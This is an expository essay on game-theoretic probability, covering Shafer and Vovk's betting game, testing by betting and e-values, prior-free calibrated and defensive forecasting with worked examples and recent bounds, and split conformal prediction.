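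The principle gives meaning only to extreme probabilities. Shafer and Vovk say that a probability of 0.4 for a single event has little or no meaning in isolation. Many such forecasts have meaning together, because Skeptic can get rich if the frequencies differ too much from them.

Cournot's principle also applies where hardly any probabilities exist. Let E be an amount that the squares of a share's daily price changes will not exceed in total over a year. An investor starts with $1 and each day holds 2/E shares for every dollar by which the price is above its starting level, selling short if it is below. By simple algebra, his capital is always

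1 + (squared distance from the starting price − sum of squared daily changes) / E,

which can't fall below zero. If the price moves by about $1 on each of 252 trading days, E is 252. Should the price ever get $50 away from its start, the investor would have multiplied his money by at least 2,500/252, or about 10. A contrarian strategy profits if the price strays too little. If neither strategy succeeds, the largest move over the year must be of the order of √252, or 16, times the typical daily move. Economists usually derive this pattern by assuming that prices are random, but Shafer needs only the assumption that nobody gets rich. The probabilist Tutubalin (2001), in *Review of G. Shafer and V. Vovk "Probability and Finance"*, called the book's results "outstanding and entirely unexpected" but said he would prefer the name "market probability".

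### The strong law as a way to get rich

Forecaster's probabilities can also vary from round to round. Under the strong law of large numbers, the average of the differences y − p tends to 0, so outcomes match forecasts in the long run. In the game-theoretic version, Skeptic has a strategy that never risks debt and makes him infinitely rich if the average does not tend to 0. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018) give a short proof in *Defensive Forecasting*.

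Choose a number ε no larger than 1/2, and let Skeptic buy ε tickets for every dollar he currently has. Each round then multiplies his capital by 1 + ε(y − p). For any t of at least −1/2, ln(1 + t) is at least t − t². Since (y − p)² is at most 1, adding up the logarithms over n rounds gives

ln(capital) ≥ ε × (sum of the differences y − p) − ε²n.

If the average difference exceeds some positive number δ after n rounds, the capital is at least e^(nε(δ − ε)). If this happens for infinitely many n, and ε is smaller than δ, the capital grows without bound. The same is true for a Skeptic who sells tickets in the same proportion if outcomes keep falling short of forecasts.

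Skeptic doesn't know δ, or in which direction the forecasts will fail, so he divides his dollar among infinitely many accounts. He puts 1/4 into buying with ε = 1/2 and 1/4 into selling with ε = 1/2, then 1/8 into each with ε = 1/4, and so on. If the average doesn't tend to 0, at least one account grows without bound, and no account can go below zero to cancel the gain.

His total might still swing up and down. To prevent this, he puts $1 aside whenever his active capital reaches $2 and keeps betting with the rest at proportionally smaller stakes. If the law fails, he does this infinitely often, so his savings tend to infinity.

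The proof does not require the outcomes to be random or independent. Reality may be an opponent who chooses each outcome after seeing both the forecast and the bet. The argument also applies to finite runs, which von Mises's axioms do not cover. If a coin priced at even odds lands heads 600 times in 1,000, a Skeptic who starts with $1 and bets a fifth of his capital on heads each time ends with about $560 million.

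### How far the two theories agree

Ville showed that betting and measure theory agree when the forecasts come from a single known distribution. An event has probability zero exactly when some strategy makes Skeptic infinitely rich if it happens. *Prequential probability* (Vovk, 2009) extends this agreement to yes-or-no forecasts from a forecaster whose method is unknown. The game-theoretic upper probability of any "analytic" event equals the highest probability that any forecasting method could give it. Analytic events include every event of practical interest.

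Frongillo (2025), in *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability*, explains why game-theoretic and measure-theoretic probability agree so often. He describes a contest in which Gambler picks a betting strategy and World picks a probability distribution over outcomes. The value of the contest is the game-theoretic price if Gambler must commit first, and the measure-theoretic price if World must. The two theories agree when neither side gains by moving second. Frongillo proves that this holds for games of any fixed finite length, under some technical conditions, even if each round has infinitely many possible outcomes. For infinitely long games, earlier theorems cover only rounds with finitely many outcomes, and the general case is open.

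The central limit theorem doesn't carry over directly to the game. It says that the rescaled sum of many small random steps approximately follows a bell curve. The theorem holds for each suitable distribution separately, but some distributions approach the bell curve much more slowly than others, and a statement in the game has to cover all of them at once. Frongillo recovers a version of the theorem by limiting the size of the steps and how far their total variance can stray.

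Critics have asked whether the betting story is just another way to describe events of probability zero. Frongillo, following Johannes Ruf and colleagues, answers that the game carries more information, because two such events have the same probability but call for different strategies. He is less convinced by the common claim that the game needs fewer assumptions, since many standard theorems also hold for a whole set of distributions, although the set is rarely specified. In *Q&A for Glenn Shafer*, Shafer (2019) claims only that the game complements the established theory and is sometimes an alternative to it.

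### Testing by betting

The approach has a practical use in statistics. Scientists usually report a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if the hypothesis under test is true. In *Testing by betting*, Shafer considers p-values too complicated to communicate to a wide audience. He proposes that scientists bet against the hypothesis and report the factor by which they multiplied their money, which he calls the betting score.

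Shafer points out in *Let's replace p-values with betting outcomes* that a betting score is also a likelihood ratio. Staking a fifth of one's capital on heads amounts to betting that heads has a probability of 60%, because the bet multiplies capital by 1.2 = 0.6/0.5 on heads and by 0.8 = 0.4/0.5 on tails. The score of 7.5 therefore means that the observed tosses were 7.5 times as probable under a coin with a 60% chance of heads as under a fair coin.

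The main advantage is that researchers may stop whenever they like. If someone recalculates an ordinary p-value after every toss and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, they are practically certain to reject a fair coin eventually, because by the law of the iterated logarithm the surplus of heads will exceed any fixed number of standard deviations. Ville's inequality limits the chance of *ever* reaching a given capital, so a researcher who rejects only at a score of 20 keeps the risk of a false rejection at 5% or less under any stopping rule. A second laboratory can also continue betting with the first one's winnings. The disadvantage is that rejection requires stronger evidence. Sixty heads in a hundred gives a one-sided p-value of 2.8%, which passes the usual 5% threshold, but the score of 7.5 is well short of 20.

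Statisticians also use a version that doesn't mention a game, called an e-value. It is a nonnegative quantity, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution that the hypothesis allows. An average of e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on one another. *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"* (2020) points out that e-values help when data are split at random, so that one part suggests a test and the other is used to carry it out. David Cox found this method flexible and efficient, but two people who split the same data differently can get very different answers. With e-values, they can average over many splits.

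E-values are not always betting strategies. Under the standard definitions, a test can break the rules of fair betting on sequences of probability zero, but Skeptic has to obey those rules on every sequence. If the hypothesis is a single distribution, he can insure himself against the probability-zero sequences at no cost. Frongillo lists as an open problem whether this also works when the hypothesis allows many distributions, each with its own probability-zero sequences.

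*A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments* (Nomura, Yamagata and Fujiwara, 2026) applies the betting method to the CHSH experiment in quantum physics. Two scientists in distant laboratories each receive one particle of a pair and choose one of two measurements, each with result +1 or −1. In a hidden-variable theory, each pair carries predetermined results for all four measurements. If those results are independent of the scientists' choices, a certain combination of correlations must lie between −2 and 2. Quantum mechanics predicts −2√2, or about −2.83, and experiments agree.

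The standard derivation of the limit assumes a probability distribution over the hidden answers. Nomura and colleagues assume none and give the scientists two capital processes. One grows without bound unless the observed frequencies match the quantum predictions. The other grows without bound if the hidden answers show a lasting correlation with the choice of measurements. They prove that if Nature works by hidden answers, at least one of the two processes must grow without bound.

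### Are Skeptic's weights a prior?

Forecaster needs no prior, but Skeptic has to decide how to bet. Suppose a thousand gamblers each start with $1 and try a different strategy against a fair coin, and one finishes with $1,000. Choosing that strategy afterwards and declaring the coin unfair would be cheating. To try all thousand, Skeptic must divide his dollar among them at the start. If he divides it equally, the winning strategy brings him only $1, which is no evidence against the coin. In general, a strategy that receives a share w of the money and multiplies it by C contributes w × C. On a logarithmic scale, the loss is −log2 w bits, the same penalty that a Bayesian forecaster incurs for a hypothesis with prior weight w.

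The resemblance is more than an analogy. Kumon, Takemura and Takeuchi, in *Capital process and optimality properties of a Bayesian Skeptic in coin-tossing games*, study a Skeptic who has his own distribution Q over sequences of tosses and bets to maximise the expected logarithm of his capital. If Forecaster's distribution is P, then after observing a sequence x his capital is exactly

Q(x) / P(x).

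Conversely, if P gives every finite sequence a positive probability, the product of P and any capital process that starts at 1 is a probability distribution. Choosing a betting strategy is then mathematically equivalent to choosing a prior over sequences.

The choice can matter a lot in the short run. Suppose Skeptic spreads his money evenly over all possible biases of the coin. After 60 heads in 100 tosses he has 91 cents, less than he started with, while a Skeptic who backed a bias of 60% has $7.50. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, he has about $22 million and the other has $560 million. The ratio between their fortunes keeps growing, but only roughly as the square root of the number of tosses, while the gains grow exponentially. Kumon and colleagues prove that this even spread, and every other prior in the same standard family (the beta distributions), leads to unbounded wealth if the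 strong law fails. They also concede that the strategy is optimal only relative to Q, and that the important question is which Q to choose.

A strategy without explicit weights can still contain a prior. *On a simple strategy weakly forcing the strong law of large numbers* shows that a single rule, based only on the average of past outcomes, is enough to make Skeptic's capital unbounded if the law fails. In a fair-coin game, a Skeptic with a symmetric beta prior also bets in proportion to the past average, scaled down slightly in the early rounds.

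The claim to need no prior is right about a test's validity but not about its power. Ville's inequality holds for any weights, so a poor choice can make Skeptic slow to notice bad forecasts, but it can't make a false alarm more likely than the inequality allows. A Bayesian's conclusions have no such protection against a bad prior.

A Skeptic who wants to detect every regularity that a computer could exploit ends up betting with the universal prior. Let Q be Solomonoff's M, and let the forecasts be even odds, so that his capital after n tosses is 2^n × M(x). M is only a semimeasure, so Skeptic throws away a little money as he plays. M gives some weight w to each distribution that a computer can approximate from below, so he always has at least w times the capital he would have if he bet with that distribution instead. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that Skeptic's capital stays bounded exactly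 when the sequence is random in Martin-Löf's sense.

This universal Skeptic also has the defects of the universal prior. Nobody can compute his bets, and a change of universal machine can multiply or divide his capital by an arbitrarily large constant. A strategy with a 100-bit description may have to multiply its money by 2^100, about 10^30, before the universal Skeptic is sure of a profit.

Shafer thinks less is needed in practice. Most users want to know whether events given a probability of about 30% happen about 30% of the time, both overall and in similar circumstances. To test this, Skeptic can average strategies over a grid of probabilities and circumstances, and ignore subtler failures such as Ville's one-sided sequences. This gives a usable test, but someone has to decide which failures matter and how fine the grid should be.

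### Judging forecasts without choosing actions

The game has no utilities and no rule for choosing what to do. Shafer argues that well-tested probabilities can guide any decision that comes up repeatedly. When the question and the data have no repetitive structure, he wrote in slides for a 2008 school run by SIPTA, a society for the study of imprecise probability, "we must weigh evidence", perhaps with the belief functions he had developed in the 1970s. A surgeon facing one unusual operation is therefore little better off than under von Mises's theory. The surgeon can now have a price for the outcome, but if it is 40 cents, no single result will show whether it was right.

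The game allows one kind of self-reference, in which a forecast can influence its own outcome, because Reality moves after hearing the forecast. Suppose a navigation service keeps announcing a 10% chance of a traffic jam, and drivers respond by filling the road. Skeptic can get rich by buying tickets on the jam at 10 cents, so the theory correctly rejects the forecasts. This doesn't mean a better forecast existed, since another announcement might have defeated itself too, but Forecaster does have a winning strategy against a broad class of tests. But unlike an agent's actions, Skeptic's bets never change what is possible in the world. The game tests only the forecasts that Forecaster actually made, so it can't be used to determine what would have followed from an action an agent didn't take.

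Logical facts fit into the protocol more easily than into the Bayesian picture. Suppose the event in round n is that the nth decimal digit of pi is 7, and Forecaster always says 10%. The rules don't require Forecaster to know the digits. A Skeptic who can calculate them can bet all his capital on each result, multiplying it by 10 when the digit is 7 and by 1/0.9 when it isn't, so his capital grows exponentially. A Skeptic who can't calculate them has no obvious way to profit. Shafer and Vovk's definitions don't limit how much computation a strategy may use, so by their standard each of these events has probability 0 or 1. For 10% to be a reasonable forecast, the gamblers must be restricted to strategies they have time to compute. Logical induction places this restriction on its traders, who bet on mathematical sentences.

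## Calibrated forecasts without a prior

The rules of Shafer and Vovk's game specify how Skeptic tests forecasts, but not how Forecaster should make them. Since the 1990s, researchers have found methods that need no prior and pass a large class of tests whatever happens. The most familiar test is calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she forecasts.

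### A Bayesian is certain of being calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be calibrated. Suppose a forecaster has a probability distribution over all possible histories of the weather, and each evening she announces her conditional probability of rain for the next day. For any rule that decides whether to select each day before its weather is known, her distribution gives probability 1 that the gap between her average forecast on the selected days and the fraction of them that are wet will shrink to zero as more days are selected. The rule may use her forecasts, for example by selecting the days on which she gives about a 30% chance of rain.

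To prove this, let p be the forecast and y the outcome, as before. For the kth selected day, divide the error y − p by k, and add up the results. By the forecaster's own probabilities, each new term has an expected value of 0, and the variance of the total never exceeds (1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...) = π²/24, or about 0.41. Such a sum converges with probability 1, and a standard lemma then implies that the average error tends to 0.

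Dawid thought this was bad news for the theory of coherence. Suppose the forecaster also announces a temperature each day, chosen so that she thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below it. Over many years, the maximum exceeds her figure 80% of the time. Anyone else would conclude that her figures are too low. But under her own distribution, the results are like independent tosses of a fair coin, so the past record has no bearing on the next result. If she corrects her figures because of the record, she abandons her distribution and is incoherent. Dawid held that people should give probability zero only to events they are prepared to ignore, and no sensible forecaster ignores the possibility of being badly calibrated.

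In a published comment, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but didn't find it alarming. He argued that coherence is a mild requirement, since a coherent person can be sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered one. Her original distribution also settles how she will respond to every possible record, so she has no reason to change her plan when a bad one arrives. Kadane added that nobody could write down such a distribution, because it would have to anticipate all future data and discoveries. His defence works for an ideal agent, but his last point supports Dawid when the forecaster is a real person, who can't foresee every record and so will sometimes have good reason to abandon her distribution.

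### A Reality that contradicts every forecast

Dawid wondered whether some distribution could take account of its own record and so be calibrated on every possible sequence. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. Suppose the chance of rain depends on the forecast in a way that keeps the two from ever being equal. If the forecast is at most 50%, the chance of rain is 50 points higher. If the forecast is above 50%, the chance of rain is 100% minus the forecast. It then rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%.

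Dawid's own version involves no chance. Reality makes it rain on every day with a forecast below 50% and on no other day. This defeats any forecaster who follows a fixed rule, Bayesian or not, and is the same trick that Putnam used against computable forecasters. The philosopher Gordon Belot points out that the forecaster fails even a very weak version of calibration, which only separates forecasts of at least 50% from those below. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) proves that any given forecaster is miscalibrated on most sequences, in the topological sense of "most". A Bayesian forecaster nevertheless gives the set of sequences on which it is miscalibrated a probability of zero.

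### Randomized forecasts

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra found that a forecaster can win this game by randomizing. Each day the forecaster assigns probabilities to several possible forecasts and draws one. Reality may know those probabilities but must choose the weather before seeing the draw.

Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%. Reality must choose the weather without knowing the result, so it can't make it rain only on the 49% days, and the share of wet days will be about the same after both forecasts. If half the days are wet, each forecast is off by one percentage point. If the share is higher than both forecasts, the forecaster moves to higher ones.

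The mathematician Sergiu Hart proved that a suitable strategy always exists. A forecaster who knew the chance of rain that Reality had set could be calibrated by announcing that chance, rounded to the nearest value on a grid. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a player who may randomize does no worse by having to commit to a strategy first. There must therefore be a randomized strategy that lets the forecaster do equally well against every Reality, even when he doesn't know the chance of rain.

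The forecaster can also avoid randomizing by announcing a narrow interval instead of a single number, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) propose in *Faster online calibration without randomization*.

Randomization has a serious limitation for forecasts that people act on. Drivers who hear a traffic forecast know the number drawn before they choose a road and respond to it, so the guarantee no longer applies.

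### Continuous tests

Another way to escape the contrary Reality is to change the test. The counterexample depends on a sudden jump at 50%, where a forecast of 49.9999% counts as low and one of 50% counts as high. Vovk and colleagues require tests to depend continuously on the forecast, so that nearly equal forecasts get nearly equal weight. For example, a test of 30% forecasts might give a day full weight if its forecast was exactly 30%, half weight if it was 29% or 31%, and no weight if it was below 28% or above 32%.

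In the betting game, Skeptic now has to announce before each forecast the number of tickets S(p) he will buy at every possible price p. Forecaster looks for a price at which S(p) is zero, so that Skeptic makes no bet. If there is no such price, then because S is continuous, Skeptic either buys at every price or sells at every price. If he buys, Forecaster sets the price of the $1 ticket at $1, and if he sells, Forecaster sets it at zero. Skeptic can't gain in either case, so his capital never grows, even if Reality sees the forecast before choosing the outcome.

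Vovk and colleagues call this method defensive forecasting. *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces it to a lemma by the computer scientist Leonid Levin and credits Akimichi Takemura with the first game-theoretic version, in 2004.

### Defensive forecasting as bookkeeping

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, reduce the method to keeping accounts of past errors. Choose a list of tests φ₁, ..., φ_d, each a continuous function of the forecast. In every round, test i adds φᵢ(p) × (y − p) to its running total, and the forecaster wants every total to stay small compared with the number of rounds. Before each new forecast, define

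S(p) = the sum over past rounds of k(p, q) × (y − q),

where q is the forecast in the past round, y is its outcome, and k(p, q) = φ₁(p)φ₁(q) + ... + φ_d(p)φ_d(q). The factor k is large when the tests treat p and q alike. A positive S(p) therefore means that outcomes have tended to exceed forecasts similar to p. The rule has three steps:

1. If S(1) is at least 0, forecast 1.
2. Otherwise, if S(0) is at most 0, forecast 0.
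3. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it equals zero somewhere in between. Find the place by binary search: evaluate S at the midpoint, keep the half of the interval over which its sign changes, and repeat. Ten repetitions locate the forecast to within a thousandth.

In all three cases, S(p) × (y − p) is at most 0 whichever outcome follows. If p is 1, S(p) is at least 0 and y − p is at most 0. If p is 0, both inequalities are reversed. In the third case, S(p) is 0.

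To see why the errors shrink, let V² be the sum of the squares of all the running totals. A new round changes V² by

2 × S(p) × (y − p) + (φ₁(p)² + ... + φ_d(p)²) × (y − p)².

The first term is never positive. The second is at most M², where M² is the largest possible value of the sum in brackets, because y − p lies between −1 and 1. After T rounds, V² is therefore at most M²T. No running total can exceed M√T in size, so every test's average error is at most M/√T. With ten tests whose values stay between −1 and 1, the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 0.03. The bound holds however the outcomes are generated.

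Vovk and colleagues tried a version of defensive forecasting with narrow bell-shaped tests on 1,000 random bits. The forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which roughly follows the share of ones so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly after the first change and rose again after the second, but paused around 50%.

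### Outcomes that look like draws from the forecasts

If the errors cancel on every test, someone looking back can treat the forecasts as if they had been the true chances. Perdomo and Recht make this precise in a lemma about quantities f(p, y) that depend on the forecast p and the outcome y. The difference that rain makes to such a quantity is D(p) = f(p, 1) − f(p, 0). If D is a weighted sum of the tests, then the average of f over the actual outcomes is within a constant times 1/√T of what one would expect if each day's weather had come from the toss of a coin whose bias is that day's forecast p.

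Since y is either 0 or 1, f(p, y) equals f(p, 0) + y × D(p). Its expected value under the imagined coin toss is f(p, 0) + p × D(p). The two differ by D(p) × (y − p), and the forecaster already keeps the running total of that quantity small. The total of f over the actual outcomes therefore stays close to its expected total under the imagined coin tosses, a property that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues named outcome indistinguishability.

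It gives a decision-maker a reason to rely on the forecasts. Suppose a power company chooses each day how much reserve capacity to buy, and always buys the amount that would be best if the forecast were the true chance of high demand. By the lemma, its total loss is close to the expected loss calculated from the forecasts, and the same is true for any fixed amount it could have bought every day. The company's choices have an expected loss no higher than that of any fixed amount. Perdomo and Recht conclude that over T days its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed choice by at most 2B√(2T), where B is the most that the day's outcome can change the loss from any choice. If B is 1, the excess over 10,000 days is at most 283, or about 0.03 per day.

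Their proof requires the decision to vary smoothly with the forecast, which rules out someone who leaves the umbrella at home at a 49% chance of rain and takes it at 50%. Fully calibrated forecasts remove this requirement. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) proves that anyone who chooses the best response to such forecasts has no regret in the long run, compared with the best fixed action. Both results compare actions on the outcomes that actually occurred, so, like the betting game, they don't cover cases where a different action would have changed the outcomes.

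### Playing against the contrary Reality

The simplest defensive forecaster has one test, which gives every day the same weight. S(p) is then just the running total of past errors, and the rule says to forecast 1 when it is positive and 0 when it is negative. When it is exactly zero, either forecast will do, so let this forecaster choose 0. If Reality makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, the game goes like this:

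| Round | Running error before the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In every round, the forecaster assigns probability 1 to the outcome that doesn't occur. Yet over any even number of rounds, the average forecast and the share of wet days are both one half, so the forecaster passes the only test it faces. Perdomo and Recht note that this rule amounts to predicting that each day will repeat the previous day's outcome.

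Adding a second test, φ₂(p) = p, detects errors that tend to come with high forecasts. S(p) becomes A + Bp, where A is the sum of the past errors and B is the sum of each past error times its forecast. With this test added, the three steps still give 0s and 1s for the first five forecasts, but they give about 31% and 60% in rounds 13 and 14. The forecasts keep alternating around 50%, and the swings shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√T. After 10,000 rounds, both the high and the low forecasts are within one percentage point of 50%.

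Vovk and colleagues show that if the tests include arbitrarily narrow ones around every value, the forecasts must tend to 50% against this opponent. It still rains exactly on the days with a forecast below 50%, but anyone who can read the forecasts only to a limited precision sees a long series of 50% forecasts, with rain on about half the days. The forecasts must keep varying slightly around 50%, because if they were exactly 50% every day, it would never rain.

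### The choice of tests

In these examples, the forecaster assumed nothing about the weather, but its forecasts depended heavily on the tests. Suppose the weather alternates between wet and dry regardless of the forecasts. The forecaster with only the average test repeats yesterday's weather and is wrong every day. Vovk and colleagues also allow tests to use other information available before the forecast. Suppose one test counts only days after a wet day and another counts only days after a dry day. If the first day is wet, a forecaster with these tests is wrong only on the second day.

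The new tests helped because tomorrow's weather depends on today's, but someone had to suspect this and add tests for it. Perdomo and Recht separate the guarantee, which is arithmetic about past errors, from the assumption that past patterns will continue, which no algorithm can guarantee. The defensive forecaster has no prior over possible worlds, but its list of tests encodes the inductive assumptions that a Bayesian would put into a prior.

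The forecaster can't avoid this choice by including every test at full strength, because each one adds to M. It can multiply a doubtful test by a small constant c, but then the bound on that test's average error rises to M/(c√T). With infinitely many tests, the squares of the constants must have a finite sum, so nearly all the tests get very little weight. This is much like spreading a prior over infinitely many hypotheses, but the effect of a small weight can be worse. A Bayesian who gives a hypothesis prior weight 2^−100 has a total log loss at most 100 bits greater than that hypothesis's, whereas a test with the constant 2^−100 has no useful guarantee until T is around 2^200.

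In one case, the method gives exactly the same forecasts as a Bayesian. Perdomo and Recht adapt it to compete with N given forecasters, called experts, whose forecasts arrive before each round. The rule weights each expert by an exponential function of its past losses. With log loss, the resulting forecast is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts, which is what a Bayesian with equal prior probabilities on the N experts would announce. Both methods therefore have the same guarantee that their total loss will exceed the best expert's by at most ln N.

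The tests also determine how the forecaster handles logical facts. In the earlier game, Forecaster predicts whether each successive digit of pi is a 7. About a tenth of the digits computed so far are 7s, so a forecaster whose tests depend only on its own forecasts will stay close to 10%. It needs no probability distribution over mathematical claims. If someone adds a test that calculates each digit and counts only the 7s, the forecaster will learn to forecast 100% for those digits. Calibration is much less useful for a single unproved theorem, because one forecast has no frequency to match.

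### How fast the errors can shrink

Full calibration, without smoothing, treats each announced value separately. If a forecaster says 30% on 100 days and it rains on 36 of them, the gap between 36 and the expected 30 adds 6 to the total error, which is the sum of these gaps over all the values used. Ji and Gu (2026) recall in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that no deterministic forecaster can keep this total small relative to the number of rounds T, so the known guarantees are for randomized forecasters.

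One method starts with defensive forecasts and rounds them at random. If the forecast is 37% and the grid has steps of ten points, the forecaster announces 40% with probability 0.7 and 30% with probability 0.3, which keeps the average at 37%. The chance of each announcement varies continuously with the underlying forecast, so continuous tests can control it. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) similarly smooths Skeptic's bets to derive the randomized form of defensive forecasting from the continuous one.

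Methods like this have a total error of order T^(2/3). Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, explains where the exponent comes from. With m values on the grid, controlling the error at each value leaves a total error of about √(mT), and rounding adds about T/m. These two errors are about equal when m is about T^(1/3). For a million forecasts, the grid would have about 100 values and the total error would be of the order of 10,000, or 1% per forecast.

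No one improved that exponent for more than two decades, until Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) lowered it in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* by studying a board game. The board starts as a row of n empty cells, each representing a narrow range of probabilities. In each turn, one player points to an empty cell and the other writes a plus or a minus in it. The second player may also erase minuses to the left of that cell and pluses to its right. A sign represents an error that has built up in one direction, and erasing it represents a chance to cancel the error. They found a strategy for the second player that keeps the number of remaining signs below n^(1−ε), up to a constant factor, after n turns, and turned it into a forecaster whose exponent is slightly below 2/3.

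Their proof didn't quantify the improvement. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson's *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* lowered the exponent to about 0.66294, the best explicit figure so far. Zhang had shown in July that a forecaster with error below the old barrier can run in polynomial time. Dagan and colleagues prove that some sequences force every forecaster to an error of at least the order of T^0.54389. For a million forecasts, ignoring constant factors, the best possible total error is between about 1,800 and 9,500.

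For continuous tests, forecasters with an error of order √T were already known, and in November 2026 Ji and Gu proved that no forecaster can do better. Some of the proof ideas came from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Fair coin tosses aren't enough to force this much error, because the forecaster can cancel past errors with many slightly biased forecasts. In their proof, the opponent therefore raises the chance of rain whenever it has rained more than forecast. To cancel the error, the forecaster has to forecast an even higher chance, and a second test then detects that its high forecasts are too high. If the running error becomes large enough, the opponent fixes the weather from then on so that the error can't shrink.

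### Passing the test without knowing anything

A calibrated forecaster may know very little. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains on alternate days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on wet days and 0% on dry days, and another always gives 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they have different Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, and it equals a calibration error plus a sorting term, which measures how poorly the forecasts sort wet days from dry ones. The first forecaster scores 0, and the second scores 0.25, all of it from the sorting term.

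Defensive forecasting lets someone who knows nothing about the weather pass any continuous test known in advance. In Shafer and Vovk's game, Skeptic's failure to get rich counts in favor of the forecasts. But if Forecaster chose them to keep Skeptic from making money, that failure isn't evidence that Forecaster knows anything about the weather.

An expert who knows the probabilities can also pass the calibration test while hiding part of what she knows. Jain and Perchet consider a place where each day has an 80% chance of the same weather as the day before. An honest expert forecasts an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry day. Another expert could stay calibrated while only ever forecasting 60% or 40%. She would say 60% on two thirds of the days when the true chance is 80% and on one third of the days when it is 20%, and 40% on the rest. An expert who exaggerates to 100%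 and 0% fails the test. In general, the test stops experts from claiming more precision than they have, but lets them blur their forecasts however they like. A financial platform could profit from this if vague forecasts keep its users on the site longer.

One response is to make the calibration standard stricter. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proves that if two sets of forecasts use the same information and both meet a sufficiently strict standard on the same outcomes, they must agree in the long run. An ignorant forecaster could then pass only by converging on the forecasts of an informed one. But no fixed method can meet so strict a standard on every sequence, because the contrary Reality can choose a sequence on which it fails.

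A more practical response is to start with informed forecasts and correct their calibration. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx and Kuleshov, 2024) shows how to adjust the output of existing forecasters so that it is calibrated on any sequence and, in the long run, scores as well as the best of them. If the original forecasters rely on assumptions that later fail, the adjusted forecasts lose accuracy but stay calibrated.

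*Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) shows that correcting a predictor to an average calibration error of at most ε, while adding at most ε² to its average squared loss, takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε³. An error of 1% therefore needs on the order of a million rounds. No method can do it faster, so a forecaster who also has to preserve this much accuracy can't benefit from the recent progress beyond T^(2/3).

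### Forecasts that change the outcome

The guarantee for continuous tests still holds when Reality sees the forecast before moving, so it covers forecasts that influence what they predict. Marx and Kuleshov mention financial markets and predictive policing as examples. Suppose that when the navigation service announces a probability p of a traffic jam, the actual chance is 0.9 − 0.8p. If the service announces 10%, jams happen 82% of the time. The only accurate forecast is 50%, and a defensive forecaster with enough tests will approach it without knowing the formula.

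When forecasts are self-fulfilling, several different ones may be accurate. For example, each bank in a series of similar banks might fail exactly when the announced probability of failure is at least 50%, because the depositors panic. A forecast of 0% for every bank would then always be right, and so would a forecast of 100%. There are no past errors before the first bank, so S(1) is 0 and step 1 of the rule gives a forecast of 1. The bank fails, the error is zero and S remains 0, so the forecaster announces 100% for every later bank too. If the programmer had put step 2 before step 1, the forecaster would have announced 0% each time and every bank would have survived. Both forecasters have perfect records on every possible test, but whether the banks fail depends on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties.

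Logical induction must also handle similar fixed points, for sentences about the reasoner's own beliefs. In the bank example, one could tell the forecaster to choose the accurate forecast that does less harm. It would then be choosing an action, and would need to know how depositors respond to forecasts it has never announced. If it has always announced 100%, it has no data on how they respond to any other forecast.

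## Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around an existing predictor's output, instead of giving a probability for each event as a calibrated forecaster does. It guarantees that the margin contains the truth at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. The guarantee requires no prior and holds even if the predictor is badly wrong. Vovk and colleagues set out the mathematics in a 2005 book. The standard modern treatment is *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024).

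### Ninety-nine past errors

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days each patient will stay. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. Take 99 past patients whose records played no part in training the model. Give each one a score, here the gap between the predicted and the actual stay.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the 90th as the cutoff.
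3. For a new patient, report every length of stay whose score would be no larger than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is three days and the model predicts a stay of five, the hospital reports two to eight days. In general, with n scores and an error allowance of α, the cutoff is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here the position is 0.9 × 100 = 90. With fewer than nine scores, the position for a 90% target is past the end of the list, so the method must report every possible answer.

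The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally probable. If the new patient and the other 99 are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new patient's score, which is still unknown, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which happens exactly when it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99. In that case, the reported range contains the patient's actual stay. Ties can only raise the chance that it does.

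This argument holds regardless of how the model works. But a poor model makes large errors, so the cutoff is high and the ranges are wide, sometimes too wide to be useful. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) applied a standard version of the method to a language model's predictions of the next token, a word or piece of a word. With 3,000 calibration samples and a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the right token 91.2% of the time but held 847 tokens on average.

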